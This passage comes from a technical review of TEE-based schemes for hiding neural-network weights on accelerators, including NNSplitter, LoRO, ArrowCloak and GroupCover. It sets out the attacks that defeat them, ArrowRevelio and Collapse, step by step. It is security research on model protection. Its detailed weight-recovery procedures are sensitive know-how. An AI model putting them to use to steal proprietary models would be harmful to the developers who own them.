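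Another repair would keep ShadowNet's structure but mask each filter with a secret weighted sum of several mask filters instead of one. Subtracting one filter from another would then no longer cancel the mask. The TEE would have to do more work to restore each output, up to 12 multiplications per value in the 64-filter layer. The masks would still all be combinations of the same 12 mask filters, and therefore low-rank, so an attacker could look for the small subspace that contains them.

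## Sparse and low-rank masks added to the weights

ShadowNet's masks failed because the accelerator held each mask alongside the filters that used it. Other schemes keep the mask R inside the TEE, which computes xR and subtracts it. Their designers make R sparse or low-rank to keep that work small.

### Why the TEE can afford them

With a sparse mask, the TEE does one multiplication per input row for each nonzero entry. If 1% of the entries in a 768 × 768 layer are nonzero, that comes to 5,898 multiplications instead of 589,824.

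With a low-rank mask R = ABᵀ, the number of multiplications in the TEE grows with the rank r, which is the number of columns in A and in B. The TEE has to compute xA first and then multiply the result by Bᵀ, because computing ABᵀ first would rebuild the full dense matrix. The rank-8 mask described earlier takes 12,288 multiplications, and a rank-1 mask takes 1,536.

*MirageNet* (2026) describes minimizing the data kept in the TEE as a key challenge for weight protection. The 1% mask needs about 41 KB, at three bytes per position and four per value. The rank-8 factors need about 49 KB, and the layer itself needs 2.4 MB.

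### Changing a few hundred weights

*NNSplitter* (Tong Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2023) changed only 275 of the more than 11 million weights in the image classifier ResNet-18. This reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 10%, the same as guessing among the ten classes. The accelerator holds the damaged model, and the TEE holds the positions and original values of the changed weights. When the accelerator returns a layer's output, the TEE corrects the few channels that the changed weights affect.

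NNSplitter saves even more memory by storing a single chosen value c in place of all the original values. It changes only weights within a small distance ε of c, and the TEE later treats each changed weight as if it had originally been c, so restoration is slightly inexact. For example, if c is 0.010 and ε is 0.001, a weight of 0.0104 that the developer changed to −0.3 is restored as 0.010.

To find the changes, the developer runs an optimizer that adjusts the eligible weights to make the classifier's errors as large as possible, with a penalty for each weight it changes. A small second network picks which filters to alter in each layer, and its reward rises as accuracy falls. The changed values must stay close to the original range of the weights, because an attacker could easily spot an extreme value. The developer also spreads the changes over many layers, which makes the damage harder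 to repair by fine-tuning. The method doesn't require retraining the original model, so it works on existing networks.

Magnitude, a 2021 scheme by Hou, Liu and colleagues, hides more of the model. It protects the largest weights, and its mask changes about 1% of the entries in each matrix.

### What a sparse mask leaves visible

Both schemes leave nearly all weights unmasked. With NNSplitter, the accelerator holds more than 99.99% of ResNet-18's weights unchanged. A 1% mask changes about eight entries in a column of 768.

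The 10% accuracy is for the damaged model as it stands, but a thief would try to repair it first. Tong Zhou and colleagues tested two repairs, limiting the size of the weights and fine-tuning on a small dataset, and found that their scheme withstood both. But their threat model does not include a public base model.

A public base model makes the repair much easier, because fine-tuning changes most weights very little. Suppose a public column is (0.20, −0.11, 0.05, 0.31) and the accelerator holds (0.21, −0.10, −0.38, 0.30). The third entry stands out, so the attacker replaces it with the public value, 0.05, and keeps the other three, which are true private values. Changes too small to stand out would probably do little damage unless the developer made a great many of them.

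Shuffling the columns as well would not help much, because a few false entries barely change a column's direction. If all 768 entries had the same size and the mask flipped the signs of eight, the cosine between the masked and original columns would be 752/768, or about 0.98. An attacker could still match the columns by direction, as ArrowMatch does.

Xiong and colleagues instead run a small dataset through the masked model and use the gradients, which measure how strongly each weight affects the error, to find the changed weights. They then fine-tune only those weights. The Collapse attack by Hanyi Zhou and colleagues reached an average accuracy of 90.54% against NNSplitter's kind of mask, compared with 91.11% when the weights had no protection.

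*DistShield* tries to remove the anomalies by changing weights in a way that preserves their overall distribution, and it uses repeated pruning to identify the most important ones. It protects 0.013% of the parameters, adds 11% to the TEE's computation time, and reports a tenfold reduction in the accuracy of model stealing. Preserving the distribution should help against an attacker who looks for odd values, but probably much less against one who compares each entry with its public counterpart. The other 99.987% of the parameters also remain visible to the attacker.

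### LoRO: a mask on every weight

A low-rank mask avoids this problem by changing every entry. Xiong and colleagues argue that a dense mask would defeat their attack because it completely hides how the weights are distributed. But removing a fully random mask inside a small TEE could make inference a hundred times slower. The masks for a 7-billion-parameter model could also take up several gigabytes, and these TEEs typically have only 128 MB of secure memory.

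LoRO, a scheme by Xiong and colleagues, builds dense masks from thin factors and reuses a few of these factors across all the layers, which reduces the secure memory it needs from gigabytes to megabytes. In tests on Intel SGX and Arm TrustZone, LoRO multiplied latency by 1.49, while running the whole model in the TEE multiplied it by 112. The model lost no accuracy and needed no retraining. Xiong and colleagues' attack reached 0.94 times the black-box accuracy against LoRO, compared with at least 3.37 times against earlier schemes.

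That result is little evidence of how well low-rank masks resist attacks designed for them. The attack has separate methods for locating sparse changes, undoing permutations and estimating scalars, but none for finding a low-rank pattern.

A low-rank mask ABᵀ changes every number in the weight matrix, but it shifts each column only within the subspace spanned by the r columns of A. The part of each weight column perpendicular to this subspace does not change. At rank 8 and width 768, the accelerator therefore holds true values along 760 of 768 mutually perpendicular directions, and the attacker has to find the other eight.

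LoRO's weights stay in their original order, which makes this easier for an attacker with the public base model W₀. Subtracting it from the masked weights gives

W̃ − W₀ = ABᵀ + (W − W₀).

The last term, the change from fine-tuning, is small. If the mask is much larger, the r strongest components of this difference are almost exactly the mask, and the attacker can subtract them. Reusing factors across layers could help the attacker further, because several layers would then reveal the same subspace. In tests by Hanyi Zhou and colleagues, Collapse, which combines several masked copies of the same weights, averaged 90.63% against LoRO, again within a point of the unprotected models.

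### ArrowCloak: one hidden direction for a whole layer

Wang and colleagues designed ArrowCloak to stop their own ArrowMatch attack, which identifies shuffled and scaled columns by their directions. The scheme combines scaling and permutation with a rank-one mask. For each layer, the TEE or the developer's server prepares the masked weights in three steps:

1. Compute a secret mask column v as a weighted sum of the layer's own columns, v = Wk, where k is a column of random coefficients.
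2. Multiply each weight column wᵢ by its own secret number pᵢ and add its own multiple of v, which gives pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv.
3. Shuffle the columns.

In matrix form, this is

W̃ = (WD + vqᵀ)Π,

where D is the diagonal matrix of the scales pᵢ, q is the column of mask coefficients and Π is the permutation. To restore the output, the TEE puts the accelerator's results back in order, subtracts the mask's contribution and divides by the scales:

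xW = (xW̃Π⁻¹ − (xv)qᵀ)D⁻¹.

The only product of x with a secret column is xv, a single number for each input row.

Take the columns (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 3), and for simplicity let v = (0, 0, 1) instead of a sum of the columns. With scales 2 and 3 and mask coefficients 10 and −20, the masked columns are

2·(1, 0, 2) + 10·(0, 0, 1) = (2, 0, 14)

3·(0, 1, 3) − 20·(0, 0, 1) = (0, 3, −11).

For the input x = (1, 1, 1), the true outputs are 3 and 4. The accelerator returns 16 and −8, in shuffled order. The TEE puts them back in order, computes xv = 1, and recovers the true outputs as (16 − 10·1)/2 = 3 and (−8 + 20·1)/3 = 4.

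Wang and colleagues found that the mask largely hid the columns' directions. It raised the average cosine distance between a private column and its public original from almost zero to about 0.90.

ArrowMatch was then much less effective. Across the same twelve combinations of model and dataset, its surrogates averaged 60.00% accuracy, or 1.10 times the black-box baseline, compared with 87.18%, or 1.65 times, against the best earlier scheme in each combination. Protection varied by model. On the sentiment task SST-2, the surrogate for BERT-Base reached 73.51%, compared with a baseline of 55.28%, while the surrogate for GPT2-XL fell below the baseline. On models fine-tuned with LoRA, surrogates averaged 1.01 times the baseline.

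On the SGX machine used for the TSQP comparison, ArrowCloak took 324 milliseconds to run ViT-Base, 725 for GPT2-Base and 6,394 for GPT2-XL. It was 2.4 to 3.6 times as fast as running the whole model in the enclave, but 42% to 50% slower than Slalom. Restoration took 40.70% of the running time, more than the GPU's computation and the data transfers combined.

These security results come from an attack that Wang and colleagues designed for schemes without a mask. They did not test an attacker who knew how ArrowCloak worked and tried to remove v, and instead relied on a mathematical argument for that case.

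### The appeal to Learning with Errors

Wang and colleagues argue that recovering weights from ArrowCloak is as hard as Learning with Errors (LWE), a problem that underlies many encryption schemes. An attacker with enough exact equations can solve for the unknowns, but in LWE every equation has a small random error and the arithmetic is modulo some number. Suppose the secret is (2, 7) and the modulus is 101. The public row (30, 45) gives 2·30 + 7·45 = 375, which is 72 modulo 101, and an error of 1 turns this into 73. The attacker sees only the row and the 73. The errors grow as the attacker combines equations, and cryptographers believe that finding a secret with hundreds of unknowns is infeasible.

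Written for many secrets at once, the problem has the form B = AS + E, where A and B are public, S is secret and E holds the errors. ArrowCloak can be written in a similar form. Because v = Wk, the masked weights equal WHΠ with H = D + kqᵀ. Undoing this and adding the public base model W₀ gives

W₀ = W̃(HΠ)⁻¹ + (W₀ − W).

The attacker knows W₀ and W̃, which correspond to B and A. The secret is (HΠ)⁻¹, and the change from fine-tuning is the error. Wang and colleagues round everything to integers in a finite field, then check that the errors follow a normal distribution with a large enough standard deviation, above about 55 for a layer 768 wide.

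Liu and colleagues found three faults in this argument, the most basic being that the reduction runs in the wrong direction. To show that ArrowCloak is hard to break, Wang and colleagues would have to show that anyone who could break it could also solve LWE. They instead rewrite ArrowCloak as an LWE problem, which at best shows that anyone who could solve LWE could break ArrowCloak. An easy problem can also be a special case of a hard one. Factoring 15, for example, is an easy case of factoring, which is hard for large numbers.

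The conversion to whole numbers also loses a scale factor. Wang and colleagues multiply each matrix by the same power of two before rounding, so the product AS includes that factor twice, while B and E include it once. Slalom divides by the extra factor after each multiplication. ArrowCloak's argument omits this step, so the equation it relies on does not hold after rounding. Reducing the numbers modulo a prime does not fix the problem.

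The third fault is that the matrices depend on one another. In standard LWE, A is uniformly random and the errors are independent of it. In ArrowCloak, the masked weights and the fine-tuning changes both depend on the private weights, and the secret is structured, consisting of scales, a permutation and a rank-one matrix. Wang and colleagues tested the distribution of the errors alone, which cannot rule out these dependencies.

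In their July 2026 paper on MOSAIC, another masking scheme, Chiang and colleagues independently found a flaw in the same argument. They noticed that replacing the fine-tuning changes with fresh random noise produces distinguishable results.

The faults in the proof remove the stated reason for believing that ArrowCloak is secure, but they don't show whether anyone can recover the weights. The cipher AES also has no proof that reduces its security to a problem like LWE, and it has withstood decades of attempts to break it.

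### ArrowRevelio: finding the direction and removing it

Liu and colleagues answered that question in August 2026 with an attack called ArrowRevelio. It relies on the fact that every column of a layer has a multiple of the same v added to it. In the small example, v points along the third coordinate. Dropping that coordinate turns (2, 0, 14) into (2, 0) and (0, 3, −11) into (0, 3), and their directions match those of the original columns without their third coordinates:

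| Masked column | Cosine with (1, 0, 2) | Cosine with (0, 1, 3) | Cosine with (1, 0), third coordinate dropped | Cosine with (0, 1), third coordinate dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 14) | 0.949 | 0.939 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 3, −11) | −0.863 | −0.832 | 0 | 1 |

In a real layer, v points in an arbitrary direction that the attacker has to estimate. The attack takes four steps:

1. **Singular value decomposition.** The attacker subtracts the average column from the masked weights and decomposes the result. The direction of the strongest component is the estimate of v's direction.
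2. **Projection.** The attacker removes the part of every masked column that lies along this direction, and does the same to the public columns. In the example, this is the step that drops the third coordinate.
3. **One-to-one assignment.** The attacker computes the cosine between every remaining public column and every remaining masked column. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the best pairing.
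4. **Least squares.** For each pair, the attacker finds the scale and the multiple of the mask direction that best turn the public column into the masked one. Subtracting that multiple and dividing by the scale gives an estimate of the private column.

The last step keeps most of what private training changed. Suppose the first column is (1, 0.1, 2.1) in the public model and (1, 0, 2) in the private one. The fit gives a scale of 1.98 and a mask coefficient of 9.84, and the estimate is (1.01, 0, 2.1). The second coordinate is the true private value, 0, because the attacker takes it from the masked column. The third is the public value, because the mask hides everything along v. In a layer 768 wide, the attacker loses only one direction out of 768 this way.

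Step 1 works because a mask strong enough to hide a column's direction also dominates the matrix. ArrowCloak reduces the cosine between a masked column and its public original to about 0.1, which requires a perpendicular mask about ten times as long as the column. The mask's squared length is then about 100 times the column's. All the masks in the layer point along the same line, so their squared lengths add up. Even if all the weight columns also shared one direction, the masks' total would still be about 100 times theirs. A weaker mask would be harder to find but would hide less. A mask only as long as the column leaves a cosine of about 0.7, which is more than enough for ArrowMatch.

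Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the interference from the weights shrinks relative to the mask as the layer gets wider. In ViT, BERT and GPT-2, they measured interference below 0.06% of the mask's strength in every layer. The estimated direction was off by at most 0.032 degrees.

### How much the attack recovered

Liu and colleagues applied ArrowCloak to six combinations of model and task, drawing the secrets in the same way as the scheme's published code. Besides text and image classification, the tasks included outlining polyps in medical images and generating pictures with Stable Diffusion 2.1. These are the results for the first four:

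| Model and task | Column positions recovered | Protected model | Rebuilt model | Agreement between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100 | 99.95% | 92.37% | 90.78% | 94.39% |
| BERT-Base, SST-2 | 100% | 91.63% | 91.86% | 99.54% |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | 100% | 90.83% | 91.06% | 97.94% |
| ViT, polyp outlines (Kvasir-SEG) | 99.92% | 89.61% | 87.58% | 98.35% |

The middle columns give accuracy for the three classifiers and, for the polyp model, the Dice score, which measures how well two outlines overlap. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the black-box baselines for the three classification tasks were between 44% and 56%. The rebuilt classifiers are at least about 35 percentage points above all of those baselines, though the two sets of protected models are not identical.

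The attack also recovered every column position, to within rounding, in the two image generators, which had been fine-tuned with LoRA, one for jewelry and one for emoji. The evidence that the rebuilt generators behave like the originals is weaker. Given the same prompts and random seeds, the rebuilt emoji generator drew the same main subject as the original, but the accessories, backgrounds and exact outlines differed. Small errors in the weights can build up over the many steps such a model takes to refine an image.

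ArrowRevelio uses no queries to the protected model and no labeled data, whereas ArrowMatch needs a small labeled set. ArrowRevelio took 11.5 seconds on BERT-Base. However, Liu and colleagues count BERT's last layer, which turns its output into a sentiment label, among the protected layers. Developers usually train this layer from random starting values, so a downloaded model has no counterpart to it. An attacker who doesn't know those values would probably have to train this small layer on a few labeled examples.

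Liu and colleagues also checked whether satisfying the conditions of the LWE argument would stop the attack. The fine-tuning changes followed a normal distribution in all 73 protected layers of BERT, but in only 39 of 48 layers of GPT-2, one of 48 in the image classifier and none of 128 in either picture generator. The attack still recovered all of BERT's column positions. They then made an artificial version of the image classifier by adding normally distributed noise to the public weights in every layer, and the attack recovered 99.91% of its column positions.

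### The exact public checkpoint

The attack depends on having the exact public checkpoint, the saved weights that the developer fine-tuned. Liu and colleagues tried it on GPT-2 with a checkpoint of the same architecture from a separate training run. It recovered 0.09% of the column positions, and the rebuilt model was 51.83% accurate on a task with two possible answers.

An attacker with several candidate checkpoints can identify the right one by comparing, for each masked column, the cosine of the best match with that of the second best. The average gap was 0.805 for the correct GPT-2 checkpoint and 0.009 for the other one. The test had only two candidates, but the difference is large enough that a longer list would probably not cause confusion. A model that a company trained from scratch, or from a base model it never released, would not be open to this attack.

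### Raising the rank

One possible repair is to use more mask directions. Liu and colleagues tested this on BERT-Base with SST-2, replacing the single column v with r columns so that each weight column gets its own combination of r masks. The attacker does not need to know r in advance, because the strengths of the components drop sharply after the last mask direction. The largest drop gave the correct rank in all 72 layers tested, for every rank from 2 to 512.

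| Mask rank | Column positions recovered | Agreement with the protected model | TEE's work to remove the mask, compared with running the layers itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

The attacker can still recover the column positions because even at rank 512, projection leaves 256 of the 768 directions, which is enough to tell the columns apart. Agreement falls because the attacker has to fill in the masked directions from the public model, which supplies two-thirds of each column at rank 512. SST-2 has only two possible answers, so 48.05% agreement is no better than guessing.

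These figures are for an attacker who uses no labeled data. At rank 256, an attacker who fine-tuned the partly rebuilt model on a small labeled set would probably get closer to the original.

The number of multiplications, shown in the last column, grows in proportion to the rank. At rank 512, removing the mask takes as many multiplications as running all the protected layers inside the TEE, so there is no reason to use the accelerator. The practical limit on rank is probably well below 512, since restoration already took about two-fifths of ArrowCloak's running time at rank 1.

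## Comparing several masked copies of the same weights

A higher-rank mask weakened ArrowRevelio because the attacker had only one masked copy of the weights. Along the masked directions, that copy holds the sum of weight and mask, and the attacker can't separate the two from that copy alone. A second copy of the same weights, masked with different secrets, could provide the missing information. Many systems produce such copies because they replace their secrets from time to time.

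In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues published Collapse, an attack that combines several masked copies of the same weights. They first proved that all computationally practical combinations of scaling, permutation, sparse masks and low-rank masks reduce to one formula, then aimed the attack at them all.

### One formula for every combination

The formula is

W̃ = (W + S + L)DΠ,

where S is a sparse mask, L is a low-rank mask, D is the diagonal matrix of column scales and Π is a permutation. A scheme that uses fewer transformations fits the formula by leaving some out. In Soter, for example, S and L are zero, Π changes nothing and every entry of D is the same scalar.

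ArrowCloak scales each column and then adds its mask, but dividing the mask by the scale, adding it to the column and then scaling gives the same result. In the previous section's example, ArrowCloak turned the column (1, 0, 2) into 2·(1, 0, 2) + 10·(0, 0, 1) = (2, 0, 14). This equals 2·[(1, 0, 2) + 5·(0, 0, 1)], which matches the formula.

The proof uses seven rules for rewriting a sequence of steps. M stands for either a scaling or a permutation:

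| Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|
| D₁D₂ = D₃ | Two scalings make one scaling |
| Π₁Π₂ = Π₃ | Two shuffles make one shuffle |
| ΠD = D′Π | Shuffling and then scaling equals scaling, with the numbers rearranged, and then shuffling |
| (W + L)M = WM + L′ | A low-rank mask stays low-rank after scaling or shuffling |
| (W + S)M = WM + S′ | A sparse mask stays sparse after scaling or shuffling |
| L₁ + L₂ = L₃ | Two low-rank masks make one, whose rank is at most the sum of theirs |
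| S₁ + S₂ = S₃ | Two sparse masks make one, with at most as many nonzero entries as the two together |

To see the third rule, take two columns a and b. Swapping them and then multiplying the first column by 2 and the second by 5 gives (2b, 5a). Multiplying a by 5 and b by 2 and then swapping them gives the same matrix.

Suppose a developer shuffles the columns, adds a low-rank mask, scales, adds a sparse mask and shuffles again. Multiplying out the brackets gives

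((WΠ₁ + L₁)D₁ + S₁)Π₂ = WΠ₁D₁Π₂ + L₁D₁Π₂ + S₁Π₂.

The first three rules turn Π₁D₁Π₂ into a single scaling followed by a single shuffle, DΠ. The last two terms are still a low-rank mask and a sparse mask, and multiplying each by the inverse of DΠ moves it inside the bracket with W, which gives the formula. Stacking more steps of the same kind therefore adds very little. For example, three rank-one masks with shuffles between them amount to one mask of rank at most three, followed by one shuffle.

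### What the general form means for security

Zhou and colleagues call the formula the "security boundary" of the four transformations because it can reproduce any practical combination of them. They also prove that adding a transformation makes a model no easier to steal, provided that copies transformed with made-up secrets look just like real ones. An attacker who holds weights masked by one transformation could then apply another with made-up secrets and run any attack that works on the combination. A developer would have to check that the made-up and real copies are indistinguishable for a particular scheme.

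So with suitable settings, the full formula is at least as strong as each of its parts. This only compares schemes within one family, and all of them could be weak. For example, the formula includes the unprotected weights, which result when both masks are zero and D and Π change nothing.

The theorem also does not cover ShadowNet, because ShadowNet gives the accelerator the masks as well as the masked weights. It excludes schemes that blend columns or transform both rows and columns too. The theorem sets no limit on the rank of L, because "affordable" means only that the TEE's work is far less than computing xW, with no stated threshold.

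### Why each change of secrets produces a new copy

Some designers change the secrets so that an attacker cannot collect many observations under one set and solve for it. Soter replaces its scalars on a schedule for this reason. Wang and colleagues write that in ArrowCloak the model's owner replaces the coefficients, the scales and the permutation "after a fixed time period". Of the seven schemes that Zhou and colleagues list as fitting their formula, Soter, LoRO and ArrowCloak change their secrets, while NNSplitter, Magnitude, TransLinkGuard and TSQP keep them fixed.

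After each change, the accelerator needs a new W̃, and the device's owner can keep the old one. Both are masked copies of the same private weights.

Comparing copies would be harmless if each had its own dense, uniformly random mask. Subtracting W + R₂ from W + R₁ leaves R₁ − R₂, which is random and gives no information about W. With low-rank masks, the subtraction also cancels W, but it leaves L₁ − L₂, whose columns all lie in the low-dimensional space that contains the columns of both masks. The attacker can then find that space without a public model.

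Subtracting one copy from the other works only if both have the same column order and the same scales. Collapse therefore starts by matching the columns of the copies. In its main version, L, D and Π change between copies while S stays fixed, as it does in the two sparse schemes. The attacker treats H = W + S as one unknown matrix until the last stage.

### Counting columns to align two copies

The first stage relies on the rank of a block of columns, which is the largest number of them that are linearly independent. Reordering the columns or multiplying them by nonzero numbers does not change the rank, so the attacker can compute it without knowing the permutation or the scales.

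Suppose the masks have rank 2, and the attacker takes 32 columns from each of two copies. If both blocks come from the same 32 columns of H, then all 64 masked columns are combinations of those 32 columns, two mask directions from the first copy and two from the second. The rank is 32 + 2 + 2 = 36. Each column that the blocks do not share adds one more independent column:

| Columns the blocks share | Rank |
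|---|---|
| 32 | 36 |
| 31 | 37 |
| 20 | 48 |
| 5 | 63 |
| 4 or fewer | 64 |

The rank cannot exceed 64, the number of columns in the two blocks, so the attacker cannot distinguish between overlaps of four or fewer columns. Two random blocks of 32 columns from a layer 768 wide share only 1.3 columns on average, so the attacker would usually see a rank of 64. Larger blocks solve this problem for the attacker. Zhou and colleagues calculate that two random blocks of 80 columns have a 93.92% chance of sharing more than four.

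With blocks of 32, the rest of the alignment goes as follows:

1. **Growing the overlap.** The attacker swaps one column of the second block for a column outside it and keeps the swap if the rank falls. Repeating this brings the rank down to 36, at which point the blocks contain the same columns in an unknown order.
2. **Pairing the columns.** The attacker leaves out one column from each block. If the two are masked versions of the same column, the rank drops to 35. Otherwise it stays at 36.
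3. **Extending to the whole layer.** The attacker adds one unmatched column to each block. The rank is 37 if they correspond and 38 if they do not.

The last step takes the most computation, because the attacker may have to try many candidates for each column. For a layer 768 wide, this step takes at most about 270,000 rank calculations per pair of copies. The attacker then knows which columns of the two copies correspond, but not their original order.

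### Removing the low-rank masks with four copies

Collapse next lines up four copies and splits them into two pairs. With rank-2 masks, the masks in copies 1 and 2 together span four dimensions. To find this mask space, the attacker takes the same four columns from both copies. These eight masked columns span eight dimensions, four from the columns of H and four from the masks. Repeating this with four other columns gives a second eight-dimensional space that shares only the mask directions with the first, so the intersection of the two spaces is the mask space. Copies 3 and 4 give a second mask space in the same way.

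Each pair of copies holds the true weights along the directions that its own masks do not touch. Because the two mask spaces differ, one pair can fill in what the other lacks. Take a column (3, 4, 1, 2), and suppose for simplicity that the masks in copies 1 and 2 affect only the first coordinate, while those in copies 3 and 4 affect only the second:

| | Mask added | Scale | What the accelerator holds |
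|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | (7, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | (20, 8, 2, 4) |
| Copy 3 | (0, −9, 0, 0) | 5 | (15, −25, 5, 10) |

Neither mask changes the last two coordinates, which are (2, 4) in copy 1 and (5, 10) in copy 3, so copy 1 has 0.4 times the scale of copy 3. Copy 1's mask changes the first coordinate, but copy 3's does not. That coordinate is 15 in copy 3, so at copy 1's scale it should be 15 × 0.4 = 6. Replacing the 20 in copy 1 with 6 gives (6, 8, 2, 4), which is twice the true column.

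In a real layer, the mask directions do not line up with coordinates, so the attacker solves a system of equations for each column. At width 768, each system has 768 equations and only nine unknowns: four coordinates in each mask space and the relative scale. The solution gives (W + S)D₁, where D₁ holds the scales of copy 1. This removes the low-rank mask and the differences in scale between copies.

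Collapse recovers the masked directions from the other copies, whereas ArrowRevelio has to fill them in from the public model, so a higher rank is less useful as a defense against Collapse. By the same counting, Collapse should still work at rank 64, where Liu and colleagues estimate that removing the mask takes the TEE an eighth of the work of running the layers. This is an extrapolation, since Zhou and colleagues describe their BERT-Base setting as using rank 2.

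An attacker may need fewer than four copies. Copies 1 and 2 alone are enough to recover the weights in 764 of 768 directions, all except the four-dimensional space of their masks. Three copies appear to be enough in principle, because the mask space of copies 1 and 2 overlaps with that of copies 1 and 3 only in the directions of copy 1's mask, so the attacker could separate the masks.

### Matching to the public model and fine-tuning

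The attacker still has to find the original column order, the scales and the sparse mask. Only at this stage does Collapse use the public base model:

1. As in ArrowMatch, the attacker matches the recovered columns to the public ones by direction, which works despite the sparse mask.
2. The attacker fits a scale to each column and looks for entries that differ unusually from the public model. Each difference is divided by the typical difference for its row and its column, so that a column that changed a great deal in fine-tuning does not cause false alarms. The attacker replaces a fixed share of the entries, those with the largest differences, with the public values.
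3. The attacker gives each column the length of its public match and fine-tunes the whole model on at most 1% of the task data.

The stages need different things from the attacker:

| Stage | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|
| Aligning columns | At least two copies | Which columns correspond across copies |
| Removing low-rank masks | Four aligned copies | Every column, up to its scale and the sparse mask |
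| Matching and repair | The public base model | The original order, approximate scales and most of the sparse mask |
| Fine-tuning | Labeled data, at most 1% of the training set | The finished surrogate model |

A developer who trained a model from scratch would therefore still lose the protection of the low-rank mask after a few changes of secrets. The attacker would know the direction of every column, apart from errors from the sparse mask, but not the order of the columns. An unrelated public model would not help recover that order, as the test of ArrowRevelio on GPT-2 showed. The protection would then depend almost entirely on the permutation.

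### How well the attack worked

Zhou and colleagues tested Collapse on BERT-Base, ViT-Base and two Qwen2.5 language models, the larger of which has 1.54 billion parameters. The tasks were image classification on CIFAR-100 and three text tasks, MNLI, SST-2 and QNLI, in which the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. This gave ten combinations of model and task. These are the surrogates' accuracies in five of them:

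| Model and task | Black-box baseline | ArrowCloak | Full formula | Full access to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, CIFAR-100 | 68.44% | 89.82% | 90.62% | 90.44% |
| BERT-Base, MNLI | 45.80% | 83.59% | 83.69% | 84.67% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, SST-2 | 51.17% | 94.14% | 92.38% | 94.14% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MNLI | 72.36% | 88.48% | 89.28% | 91.41% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, QNLI | 67.58% | 92.97% | 92.26% | 93.75% |

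Across all ten, the surrogates averaged 89.97% against the full formula, compared with 91.11% for surrogates built with full access and 62.51% for the black-box baseline. Against the five existing schemes tested (NNSplitter, LoRO, TSQP, TransLinkGuard and ArrowCloak), their averages ranged from 90.33% to 90.63%. No surrogate in the 60 tests was more than three points below the one built with full access.

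Each of these figures comes from a single random seed, so differences of a point or two mean little. For instance, the ViT surrogate built from masked weights slightly outperformed the one built from the true weights. But the gap of about 27 points between the attack and the baseline is far too large to be due to chance.

To check that the accuracy did not come from fine-tuning alone, Zhou and colleagues compared each stage's output with the true secrets. They attacked BERT-Base on MNLI, protected by the full formula, and averaged three runs. Collapse aligned 100% of the columns across copies, recovered the low-rank masks with 0.03% error, and found the original position of every column. It located 99.22% of the entries that the sparse mask had changed, and 99.36% of the entries it flagged were correct. They did not repeat this check on the larger models.

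All the tasks are classification, even for the Qwen models, which people mainly use to write text. Small errors in the weights could matter more when generating text, as they did in the image generators that ArrowRevelio rebuilt.

The experiments also applied only the weight transformation from each scheme, not the whole system. A full system may keep some layers in the TEE or add other protections. Soter is one example. Its scaling fits the formula, but Zhou and colleagues did not test it. They discuss ShadowNet and GroupCover, a 2024 scheme that mixes groups of columns, but did not attack either. They also propose two further transformations, which mix columns and rows and are meant to resist Collapse.

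### When changing secrets weakens protection

Zhou and colleagues conclude that changing the secrets more often can make a model easier to steal. After three changes, the attacker has the four copies that Collapse needs. This would happen almost immediately if the system changed its secrets every few rounds of inference, but would take three months if it changed them monthly.

The conclusion follows from how the attack works, but Zhou and colleagues did not test how the number of copies affects accuracy. For ArrowCloak, the schedule may hardly matter, since ArrowRevelio already succeeds with one copy and the exact public checkpoint. Extra copies matter more when the mask has a higher rank or the attacker has no public model.

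Changing the sparse mask as well would not necessarily help. If each copy masks a different random 1% of the entries, only about one weight in 10,000 is masked in both of any two copies. An attacker who could align two copies could therefore read almost every weight from one or the other. A fixed sparse mask at least hides the same entries in every copy.

Alignment is the hard step for the attacker, because changing sparse masks disturb the rank. Zhou and colleagues suggest repeating each count on small random sets of rows. Sets without masked entries give the normal rank and the others give a higher one, which also shows roughly where the masked entries are. They argue that the rest of Collapse would then work much as before, but did not test this version.

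Whether the suggestion works probably depends on how sparse the mask is. Counting across two blocks of 80 columns takes about 160 rows, or 25,600 entries. At NNSplitter's density, fewer than one of these entries would be masked on average, so clean samples would be common. With Magnitude's 1% mask, about 256 would be masked, so the attacker would almost never draw a clean sample and would need another way to align the copies, such as comparing each one with the public model.

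A system could avoid the problem by never changing the masked weights. As with a dense mask, reusing one W̃ gives the attacker no new information if the TEE applies a fresh one-time mask to every input. Reusing a small set of input masks to save work would remove this protection, and Saini and colleagues show that it can expose all the weights.

If a developer must change the secrets, keeping the same mask directions and changing only their coefficients would limit what an attacker can learn. Every copy would then hide the same few directions, so comparing the copies would reveal roughly what a single copy does.

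## Schemes that mix rows and columns

ArrowMatch and Collapse both match columns one at a time. This works because scaling, shuffling and adding masks turn each true column into exactly one column on the accelerator. Mixing removes this one-to-one correspondence by making each column on the accelerator a combination of several true columns.

The input x = (2, 1) and the columns (3, 4) and (1, 2) again give true outputs of 10 and 4. The TEE could expose the sum of the two columns, (4, 6), and the second column plus twice the first, (7, 10). Neither is a multiple of a true column. The accelerator multiplies x by these and returns 14 and 24. The TEE then computes 24 − 14 = 10 and 2·14 − 24 = 4, which are the true outputs.

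In general, the accelerator holds W̃ = WM for a secret invertible matrix M. As with scaling and permutation, the TEE's work stays small only if M⁻¹ takes little computation to apply. Some schemes therefore mix only a few columns together. Others let the accelerator compute several layers on mixed values before the TEE undoes the mixing.

If a few columns are mixed only with one another, they still span the same small space, and an attacker with the public base model can look for that space. Liu and colleagues conclude from their attack on ArrowCloak that a scheme must hide the structure that columns share as well as each column's direction.

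### GroupCover: filters that cover one another

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) attacked earlier schemes and recovered about 97% of the secret model. They attributed the attack's success to a lack of randomness in the disguises. Their replacement, *GroupCover*, sorts a layer's filters into groups and replaces each filter with a secret mix of the filters in its group, so that the weights mask one another.

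The accelerator holds the mixed filters. The TEE keeps the mixing coefficients and undoes the mix after each linear layer. If filters were mixed in groups of four, the TEE would do four multiplications per output value, compared with 576 if it applied a 3 × 3 filter to 64 channels itself.

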